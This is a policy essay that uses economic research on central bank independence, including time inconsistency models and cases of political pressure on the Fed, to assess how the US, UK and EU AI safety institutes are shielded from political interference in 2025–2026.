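# What central bank independence teaches about protecting AI safety institutes from political pressure

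## Central bank independence and AI safety institutes: the basics

A central bank is independent when it sets interest rates without taking orders from elected politicians. Most rich democracies made their central banks independent during the second half of the twentieth century, and economists have since spent decades studying which legal protections limit political interference and what countries gain from them. AI safety institutes, the oldest of which dates from 2023, are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures. Their results can be awkward for a government, for example when a model that a leading national company is about to release turns out to help people break into computer networks. Most of these institutes have few of the protections that central banks have.

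### What a central bank does

A central bank issues a country's money and holds accounts for commercial banks. It sets the interest rate that these banks earn on their accounts, or pay when they borrow from it, and they pass changes on to their customers. When the central bank lowers the rate, mortgages and business loans become cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employers hire more people. If spending exceeds what the economy can produce, prices rise faster. Raising the rate has the opposite effect.

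A rate cut makes loans cheaper almost at once and creates jobs within months, while much of the inflation follows a year or two later. A government facing an autumn election therefore gains from a rate cut in the spring, and whoever governs afterwards has to deal with the higher prices. Governments are also large borrowers, so a lower rate makes their own debt cheaper. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), noted in a lecture that President Trump has defended his calls for lower rates partly on budgetary grounds.

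The temptation does damage even when the public anticipates it. In *Central bank independence*, a speech he gave as president of Germany's Bundesbank, Nagel (2026) traced this argument to a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The paper was about time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one for the promiser to carry out when the time comes. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government's loss from inflation of π is aπ²/2, where a measures how much it dislikes inflation. The government also gains b(π − πᵉ) when inflation exceeds πᵉ, the rate the public expected, because surprise inflation temporarily raises output and employment.

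Once people have signed wage contracts and loans, πᵉ is fixed, and the government does best by choosing π = b/a. But workers and lenders can work this out, so they expect b/a from the start. There is no surprise, and the country ends up with inflation of b/a and no extra jobs. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would be better off by b²/(2a). In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the model, this banker has a larger a and so chooses a lower inflation rate, b/a.

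### What independence means

Even when a central bank is independent, elected politicians write its objective into law, choose its leaders and question them in public. Its independence may also cover only part of its work. According to Kohn, independence in the United States covers interest rates and emergency lending to banks, but not bank regulation, which he regards as more inherently political.

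Legal independence is the protection from political control that a body's statute provides. The Fed has a good deal of it. It controls its own budget, its governors serve long terms that end at different times, and a president may remove a governor only "for cause", which lawyers generally take to mean serious misconduct, not disagreement over policy. Actual independence is how far a body makes decisions without political direction in practice. The Fed's governors had much the same protections in the early 1970s, yet President Nixon put heavy private pressure on its chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low. Because this kind of weakness doesn't appear in a statute, economists have looked for outward signs of it. Nagel mentions one they often use, which is how often a country's central bank governors leave office. He also mentions the objection that high inflation may cause a governor's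 departure rather than result from it.

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer drew another distinction in 1994, between goal independence and instrument independence. Goal independence is the freedom to choose the aim. The European Central Bank has some of it, because the EU treaties make price stability its main objective without defining the term, and the bank itself chose a target of 2 percent inflation. Instrument independence is the freedom to choose how to pursue an aim set by others. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and a Bank of England committee sets the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Debelle and Fischer favoured instrument independence but not goal independence, because they thought a democracy should set the aims of its own economic policy.

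### How central banks became independent

During the Second World War the Fed agreed to hold down interest rates on US government bonds so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply. It bought as many bonds as it took to keep their price up. These purchases created money, which left the Fed with little means of resisting inflation. When the Korean War pushed prices up in 1950, Fed officials wanted to stop, but President Truman and the Treasury wanted them to continue. On 4 March 1951 the Treasury and the Fed announced that they had reached an accord, and the Fed was soon free of the commitment without any change in the law. Histories of the Fed's independence usually start with the accord, and in May 2026 Kohn judged threats to that independence to be the most serious since 1951.

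West Germany wrote the principle into law in 1957, when it founded the Bundesbank and freed it from government instructions. Few countries followed at the time. In the 1970s, oil prices jumped and many central banks lost control of inflation. Inflation passed 12 percent in the United States in 1974 and 14 percent in 1980, and reached about 24 percent in Britain in 1975, while in West Germany it peaked at around 7 percent. Economists came to attribute a good part of the difference to political pressure on central banks, and the Bundesbank became their favourite example of an independent one. The example is weaker than it looks, because German voters disliked inflation intensely, which could explain both the independent bank and the stable prices.

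New Zealand passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act in 1989, after more than a decade in which inflation was often above 10 percent. The Act made price stability the bank's main task and required the finance minister and the governor to sign a public agreement on a target, at first inflation of 0 to 2 percent. The governor then chose how to reach the target and could lose the job for missing it. Ministers could override the target, but only by a published order. Other governments closely studied this combination of instrument independence and a target that politicians set openly.

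Central bank independence spread quickly in the 1990s. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required countries that wanted to join the euro to make their central banks independent. Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of winning the 1997 election, and Japan rewrote its central bank law the same year. Many countries in Latin America and formerly communist Europe passed similar laws.

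### What an AI safety institute does

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Ten other countries have since created similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institutes are best known for testing new models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI.

An institute first needs access to a model. The developer usually lets the institute use it before release through the company's own servers and keeps the underlying files. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to certain powerful models before a developer shares them with selected partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An institute needs no permission to use an open-weight model, because the developer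 posts the files for anyone to download. The US body could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way.

Staff then choose which dangers to look for. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the US body concentrates on whether models can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. For each danger, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A simple evaluation is a set of expert questions with known answers. A more realistic one gives the model software tools and asks it to break into a practice network. Testers may also try to talk the model out of its safeguards, or measure "uplift", which is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide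 to public comment on 24 November, three years after the first institutes began work.

Test scores need interpretation because a model may have passed by finding a shortcut, without the skill under test, or failed only because the testers gave it poor tools. After checking for these errors, the institute usually reports first to the developer, who can repair a weakness before release, and often to other parts of government. It makes some results public. The British institute's directors wrote directly to the head of government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), while a typical research finding appears on the institute's website. In one recent finding published there, the AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier,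 a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

### The British, American and European bodies in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of a government department, so it has no separate legal existence, and no statute defines its tasks. The department's current name is unclear, because in late November 2026 the institute's website gave it as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while a House of Commons committee was by then overseeing a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI cannot compel companies to share models and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, relies on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among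 the gaps in British AI policy.

The US body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it by administrative decision in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that the department could alter or abolish the institute just as easily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

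Its duties have changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government. It lists the centre's tasks as including testing models for security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but "independent" seems too generous. NIST's director is also CAISSI's acting head, and the same story reported that officials had asked its staff to answer informally to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research, though it still issues guidance.

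CAISSI has no power to compel anyone. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and the June executive order explicitly does not authorise a licensing system. In October, CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling AI incidents, which are also voluntary (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the European AI Office in January 2024 within its department for digital policy. The Office draws its powers from a statute, the EU AI Act, which came into force that August. Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine companies that do not comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover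 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers. The Office is the only one of the three bodies that can force a developer to cooperate, but it is no more independent of politicians than the other two, because its staff work for the Commission and the commissioners are political appointees.

### Binding decisions and findings

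When the Bank of England's committee votes to raise interest rates, the new rate applies to commercial banks' accounts almost immediately, without a minister's approval. A finding from AISI or CAISI changes nothing until somebody else acts on it. The developer may fix the model or ignore the advice, or a part of government may act using powers that the testers lack.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but that the test results seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Three bills before Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Hashim,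 Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, observed that one of these bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release and so in effect formalise what the administration already does.

This changes what the designers of an evaluation body need to protect. A politician who dislikes an interest rate has to overrule the central bank or put pressure on the people who run it, which usually leaves some trace. An unwelcome evaluation is easier to get around. Officials can delay it, keep it from the public or decide without it, while the institute's staff keep their jobs and go on testing.

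## How politicians have put pressure on central banks and AI safety institutes

A government that wants an independent body to change a decision usually tries quick methods, such as a telephone call or a public insult, before it tries to rewrite the body's statute. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) note that well-known cases of political pressure have revived doubts about how much legal safeguards achieve. The table lists seven methods of applying pressure and the traces that outsiders can look for.

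| Method | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public attack | President Trump's posts demanding lower interest rates | The posts themselves, and market prices in the minutes after them |
| Private persuasion | President Nixon's talks with Arthur Burns | Official diaries and visitor logs; archives, often decades later |
| Investigation | The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell in 2026 | Court rulings, statements by the target, and any link in timing to a policy dispute |
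| Allied appointment | Argentina's new central bank governor in 2010 | How often the post changes hands, and the newcomer's career and stated views |
| Changed mandate or name | The conversion of the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 | The old and new lists of tasks, side by side |
| Budget cut | Rare for central banks, which mostly earn their own income | Money requested against money granted, and whether a cut followed an unwelcome decision |
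| Suppressed publication | The halt at the US institute in June 2026 | Gaps in the list of reports, and models that the institute tested without publishing anything |

Private persuasion and suppressed publication are the hardest kinds of pressure to detect, because outsiders may never learn that a conversation took place or that a report exists. AI developers' own documents help a little. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card", which describes the model's tests and often credits outside testers. Transformer noticed that the cards for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This difference gives journalists and legislators something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove that anyone suppressed American findings. The American institute may have found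 less or reported its findings privately.

### How often politicians press central banks

Most of the famous cases come from a handful of countries. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, studied 118 central banks using country reports that two research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International, write for business clients. For each quarter from 2010 to 2018, she recorded whether a report mentioned political pressure on the bank, which way the politicians were pushing, and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. The firms cover small economies about as regularly as large ones, so a bank does not appear to face more pressure just because the world's newspapers follow it.

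About 10 percent of the banks reportedly faced political pressure in an average year, and 39 percent faced it at least once. According to Binder's summary of *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, politicians wanted easier monetary policy in more than 90 percent of cases, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

Legal independence made almost no difference to how often politicians applied pressure. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024) gives the example of Turkey, whose central bank faced reported pressure in 60 percent of quarters despite scoring about 0.9 on a 0-to-1 index of legal independence, near the top tenth of all central banks. Stronger legal protection went with slightly less pressure only in poorer countries. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with strong checks and balances, and the strongest predictor of it was a nationalist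 president or ruling party.

This evidence does not show that statutes are useless. A government that can give its central bank orders has no need to attack it, so there may be few reports of pressure on some of the least independent banks. Binder acknowledges that her method also misses any pressure the firms' analysts could not see. A law that fails to prevent pressure may still help a bank withstand it.

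Binder found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of political pressure even when the central bank had reportedly resisted. She suggests that people start to doubt the bank, expect higher prices and set their own prices and wages accordingly. Another possible explanation is that governments demand low interest rates when they are already spending heavily, and the spending pushes up prices. If Binder is right, readers who know that officials pressured an AI safety institute may likewise distrust its next report, even if its staff changed nothing.

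Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports. They found that populist politicians were more likely than others to press their central banks in public, unless financial markets constrained them, and more likely to obtain interest rate concessions. Populists often won these concessions without changing the bank's legal status.

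Political pressure can come before changes in the law, as it did in Argentina. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner wanted to pay for government spending out of the central bank's reserves, and the governor, Martín Redrado, resigned over the dispute in January 2010. His successor was more compliant. In 2012 a new charter added financial stability and growth "with social fairness" to the bank's aim of stable prices, and let the government borrow reserves that the bank's board judged surplus. Binder had recorded pressure on the bank in each of the three years, so in this case an outsider could have seen the legal change coming.

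### Nixon and Arthur Burns

Richard Nixon believed he had lost the 1960 presidential election because of tight monetary policy. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and adviser, chair of the Fed. The economist Burton Abrams examined Nixon's secret White House recordings in a 2006 article. On the recordings, Nixon urges Burns during 1971 to ease policy ahead of the next year's election, and Burns tells him in December that the Fed has just cut one of its rates. White House aides also used the press to put pressure on Burns. They planted a story that he wanted a large pay rise while asking workers to accept less, and another that Nixon might enlarge the Fed's board, which would have diluted the chair's influence.

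The Fed's main short-term interest rate fell from about 5.5 percent in August 1971 to about 3.3 percent in February 1972, and Nixon won in a landslide that November. The wage and price controls he had imposed in August 1971 held inflation down until after the vote. Burns had his own reasons to cut rates, since unemployment was close to 6 percent. The oil shock of 1973 would have raised prices under any chair. The recordings prove that Nixon applied pressure, but not how much of the later inflation it caused.

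Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, tried to estimate this in *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He used archives to compile a record of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had about 160, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years. Because a president may meet the Fed chair for innocent reasons, such as a banking crisis, Drechsel used a statistical model in which contacts, interest rates, prices and output all influence one another over time. He set the model to treat the burst of contacts in late 1971 as mainly the result of political pressure, and could then use it to identify similar episodes under other presidents.

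He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by roughly 8 percent, with no gain in output. This is close to what Barro and Gordon's model predicts. Expected inflation also rose more than it does after an ordinary rate cut. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one unusual period, in which the United States also stopped exchanging dollars for gold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

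### Attacks on the Fed in public

Trump has mostly pressured the Fed openly, so economists can measure how investors react. Traders can buy contracts that pay out according to the Fed's interest rate in a future month, and the price of a contract reflects the rate they expect. Francesco Bianchi and co-authors (2023), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, compared these prices just before and just after each tweet in which Trump criticised the Fed during his first term. Other news is unlikely to explain a price change in so short a window.

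Expected interest rates fell after the tweets, and fell more for months further ahead. A single tweet had a tiny effect, and an early version of the study put the total at around a tenth of a percentage point. Share prices rose, apparently because investors thought the Fed would partly give in and welcomed lower rates. The study measures what investors believed about the Fed in the minutes around each tweet. It also estimates that the tweets affected actual policy, but this depends on a longer chain of statistical assumptions.

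By 2025 markets were reacting differently. The Bundesbank economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau measured how US government bonds, shares, gold and the dollar's rate against the euro moved around the time of Trump's posts and selected press reports since his return to office. They then used a model to track the effects over time, and Nagel presented the results in April 2026. Bond yields fell again, which suggests that investors still expected lower rates. But this time share prices also fell, gold rose sharply and the dollar weakened.

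Investors were moving from American shares into government bonds, and out of American assets altogether. Frankovic and Karau found no rise in expected inflation, the harm that the theory of central bank independence predicts. They concluded that investors were worried about American institutions more broadly. Nagel says attacks on central bank independence "backfire". That seems fair for the economy, but a president who wanted cheaper government borrowing did see yields fall.

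No comparable measure exists for an attack on an AI safety institute, because nobody trades a contract on what its next report will say.

### The criminal investigation of Jerome Powell

Trump appointed Jerome Powell as chair of the Fed in his first term and spent much of 2025 demanding that he cut interest rates faster. That June, Powell answered senators' questions about the roughly $2.5 billion renovation of the Fed's headquarters, and Trump's allies accused him of misleading the senators. On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for evidence in a criminal case, and threatened to indict Powell over his testimony.

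Powell made this public in a video two days later. He called the building work a pretext and said he was being threatened because the Fed had refused to set interest rates as the president preferred. Trump said he knew nothing about the investigation. He could remove a Fed governor only for cause, and his attempt to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, was already before the courts. A criminal charge might have supplied a cause to remove Powell or persuaded him to resign.

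The disclosure brought Powell allies. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. The Republican majority on the committee was so small that his vote could hold up Trump's choice of the next chair. In March a federal judge, James Boasberg, threw out the subpoenas. He found that their main purpose was to press Powell to give in or resign, and that prosecutors had produced essentially no evidence of a crime. On 24 April the US attorney in Washington, Jeanine Pirro, closed the investigation and left the Fed's inspector general to look into the building costs. Tillis then dropped his opposition to Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to succeed Powell.

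Powell could fight because he had a protected job and a large audience, and because the Senate had something the president wanted. The head of an AI safety institute usually has none of these advantages, and a minister who can replace the head does not need a prosecutor to apply pressure.

### The US institute from 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models. After Trump took office in January 2025, the institute did not take part in that winter's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Axios also reported that a draft press release kept "safety" in the institute's name and most of its responsibilities.

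In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a few days earlier he had described a place where companies could find out whether a model was safe, and had added "we're not going to regulate it". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission would continue under a new name, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, judged the renaming "more than cosmetic". The centre continued to test models, and it published critical evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

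In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on Monday 20 April and had left by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had removed him because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. The administration was openly feuding with the company and had designated it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose.

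The Commerce Department gave a blander account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. In this account, Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

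In May the department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the instruction.

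A week earlier Trump had signed the executive order on government access to new models, which also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Testing for one of the most sensitive dangers was moving towards the security agencies and out of public view.

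The first recorded objection from Congress came from Budd (2026), a senator from North Carolina and, like the president, a Republican. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on it and the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

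The halt was only partial. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which called the Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute, followed six days later. In it, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both reports found Chinese models behind the American leaders, which suits a government that wants to advertise its lead but doesn't make the findings wrong.

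Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. An official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was an interim one (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A department spokesperson said NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime (The Daily Signal, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

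On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the changes of director, the missing web pages and the blocked reports by 1 September. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to study these and publish "as appropriate". His letter is unreliable on Fall's departure, since he writes on the first page that Fall resigned and on the second that the White House ousted him. The other accounts support only the resignation.

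### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said the shift had begun six months earlier, when Lutnick invited the two men to help manage the centre. That would be around the time of Collin Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI.

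The Associated Press story about informal reporting to the White House, which ABC News carried on 8 November, relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The same story gives the opposing view, that being close to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. It is short of both, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI's small part in the decision to block Anthropic's models is some evidence for this view. An institute that nobody consults is safe from interference only because it has no influence, and its staff could reasonably prefer some supervision if it gave them a say in decisions.

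UK AISI is further evidence that an institute can have influence in government without giving the government control over what it publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer attributes part of the institute's influence to its government connections. Yet it has kept publishing. In July 2026 it released test results for two leading Chinese open-weight models and said that it would test a third once the developer posted the files.

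Under the American arrangement, the staff would report to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly helped to stop publication in June. An informal reporting line also creates little paperwork, so a legislator may later find no record of who gave an instruction. If the aim is better coordination, CAISSI could send a liaison officer to the White House while its director kept authority over tests and reports.

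### The change of name in Britain

The British government renamed its institute before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on security risks from AI, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

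Britain and the United States had both just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, so critics thought the British government was adopting the language of the new administration in Washington. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that it had focused on security from the start. Its published work largely supports him, because it had tested whether models could help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons since its first year.

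Kyle announced the change under his own name and described the new remit, and critics could object in Parliament. The institute lost some of the topics it might have studied, but it did not lose its director over the change, and it kept its access to models and its ability to publish. Lutnick also announced the American renaming of June 2025 openly, and testing continued. The trouble at CAISI came the following spring.

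### Separating interference from changes of policy

Elected governments are entitled to change what public bodies do, and the officials in most of these cases were probably acting within their powers. But being legal is not enough to make a change acceptable. Argentina's Congress passed a new central bank charter in 2012, and New Zealand's parliament passed amendments in 2018 that gave its central bank a second aim alongside stable prices and put a Treasury representative on a new committee for setting interest rates. Both laws reduced independence on paper. But New Zealand's government openly set new aims and left the bank to pursue them, while Argentina's gave itself easier access to central bank money it had already been taking.

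Similarly, telling an AI safety institute what to study in future is different from acting against a particular finding, a particular person or the institute's ability to report. By that standard, the 2025 renamings were changes of policy, as was the September 2026 order that put "Super Intelligence" into CAISSI's name and applied to the whole federal government. Fall's resignation is evidence of instability, but nothing published so far establishes that anyone forced him out.

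The removal of Collin Burns is harder to judge. A government may choose who leads a unit inside its departments, and it could reasonably hesitate over a director who would be testing his former employer's models. But that concern would apply equally to OpenAI, where Burns had also worked, and the reported objection was to Anthropic. If the Post's sources are right, the White House let a quarrel with one company influence its choice of the person who would test that company's products.

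The halt in publication is the clearest case of interference. The administration did not announce it, and it conflicted with the published AI Action Plan. National security is a serious defence, but it does not explain the whole pattern. Details of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, yet the centre published results on the hacking skills of two Chinese models in July, and findings about Chinese censorship would not help a hacker.

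Critics most fear that someone will change a test result, but none of these reports documents that happening. Outsiders can check for it by comparing results when two institutes test the same model. The American and British institutes both tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. The American institute rated the model's hacking ability equal to that of a closed model released about four months earlier, which is consistent with the gap the British institute reported for leading open-weight models.

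## Deciding which tasks should be kept from politicians

Voters cannot remove the people who run an independent body, so a legislature needs a good reason to put any task outside politicians' control. Technical difficulty is a weak reason, because ministers can take expert advice and still decide themselves. Economists identified a stronger reason called time inconsistency, which is a government's incentive to abandon a policy after people have relied on it. Their model of this problem also shows what a country gives up when it delegates, which helps in deciding how far an AI evaluation body should resemble a central bank.

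### The inflation model with numbers

A common version of the model gives the government a target for output as well as for inflation. Its loss is

½π² + ½λ(y − k)², with y = a(π − πᵉ)

Here π is again inflation, and πᵉ is the rate people expected. Output, y, is measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, and k is the value of y the government wants. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output relative to inflation, and a is how strongly output responds to surprise inflation.

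Once expected inflation, πᵉ, is fixed, the government raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation, π, equals the benefit, λa(k − y). People again foresee this, so output stays at its normal level (y = 0) and inflation settles at λak. With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 2 percent.

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) compares three outcomes, and these numbers rank them in the same order. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 4, all of it from disappointing output. Without a binding promise, the loss is 6. The government does best, with a loss of about 2.7, if it persuades people to expect zero inflation and then creates inflation of 1.3 percent. The temptation to do this makes a promise of zero inflation hard to believe.

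Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker has a smaller λ. If it is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4 percent. The government's loss, still calculated with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 6 to 4.08, almost as low as with a binding promise.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because a very strict one lets employment vary too much after a shock. Suppose an oil shock would reduce output by 3 percent if the bank did nothing. A policymaker with λ = 0.5 accepts an extra percentage point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 percent. The stricter banker accepts only about 0.3 of a point, so output falls by 2.7 percent.

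A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that in simple cases a government can avoid this cost by giving an ordinary policymaker a suitable target. In the example, the target would be minus 2 percent, which the policymaker would overshoot by 2 points, leaving inflation at zero. The designers of an AI body have a similar choice. They can appoint people who worry about AI more than the public does, or they can give ordinary experts a clear written aim. A written aim is easier to defend in a democracy because voters can read it and argue about it.

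### Houses on a flood plain

Time inconsistency is different from short-sightedness, though the two are often confused. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) assumes a government that wants what is best for its citizens and takes the whole future into account, and shows how it still ends up with a bad result. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to live. Once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build there because they know this.

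A similar problem arises with taxes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes a government that needs revenue after people have already saved. Taxing those savings at 100 percent can no longer discourage anyone from saving, so it looks like the least harmful tax. But people who expect this tax save nothing, so the government has to tax wages more heavily.

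Time inconsistency can lead even a patient and well-meaning government to break a promise that it was right to make. This is a separate problem from short-sightedness, which can make politicians ignore harm that will come after the next election, but a government can have both.

### Whether AI releases have the same structure

The flood plain example fits AI better than the inflation example does. Suppose a government announces that nobody may release a model capable of serious cyberattacks unless its safeguards withstand expert testers. Developers decide how much to spend on those safeguards months before release. When the model is ready, everyone can see how much a delay would reduce sales and perhaps the country's lead over its rivals, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain.

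In an invented example, delaying the release of a finished model would cost the country 10, most of it borne by the developer. Releasing the model with weak safeguards would bring an expected harm of 6. Strong safeguards would have cost the developer 1 and reduced the expected harm to 1. If the finished model has weak safeguards, the government does better to waive its rule than to delay the release, since 6 is less than 10. A developer that expects the waiver doesn't pay for strong safeguards, so the country bears the expected harm of 6. Under a binding rule, the developer would have paid for them, and the total cost, including expected harm, would have been 2.

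Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank safety regulation as another example of the problem. A government may promise never to rescue a reckless bank, but a rescue can look like the lesser evil once the bank is about to fail. It is uncertain how strongly the expectation of waivers would affect AI developers, because they must also consider lawsuits, customers and their own employees.

The comparison with inflation has two other weaknesses. Expected inflation gives the government no benefit, whereas an expected waiver still brings an AI model to market sooner. In the economic model, a central banker with a small λ also lowers inflation without lowering average output, but a binding AI threshold would sometimes delay a useful, harmless product.

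The millions of workers and lenders who form expectations about inflation can't bargain with the central bank, but a handful of frontier developers can bargain with a government. One of them could make a delay more painful by signing up large customers before the tests are finished. But because there are so few developers, a government can also inspect them early. Kydland and Prescott noted that a law against building on the flood plain would also solve their problem, and a check on safeguards halfway through a model's development would work similarly.

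Barro and Gordon found that reputation can partly replace a legal commitment. If people respond to a broken promise by expecting high inflation the next time, the government has something to lose by cheating. But this depends on people noticing the broken promise. Governments publish inflation figures every month, while a reckless AI waiver might cause no visible harm for years, or ever.

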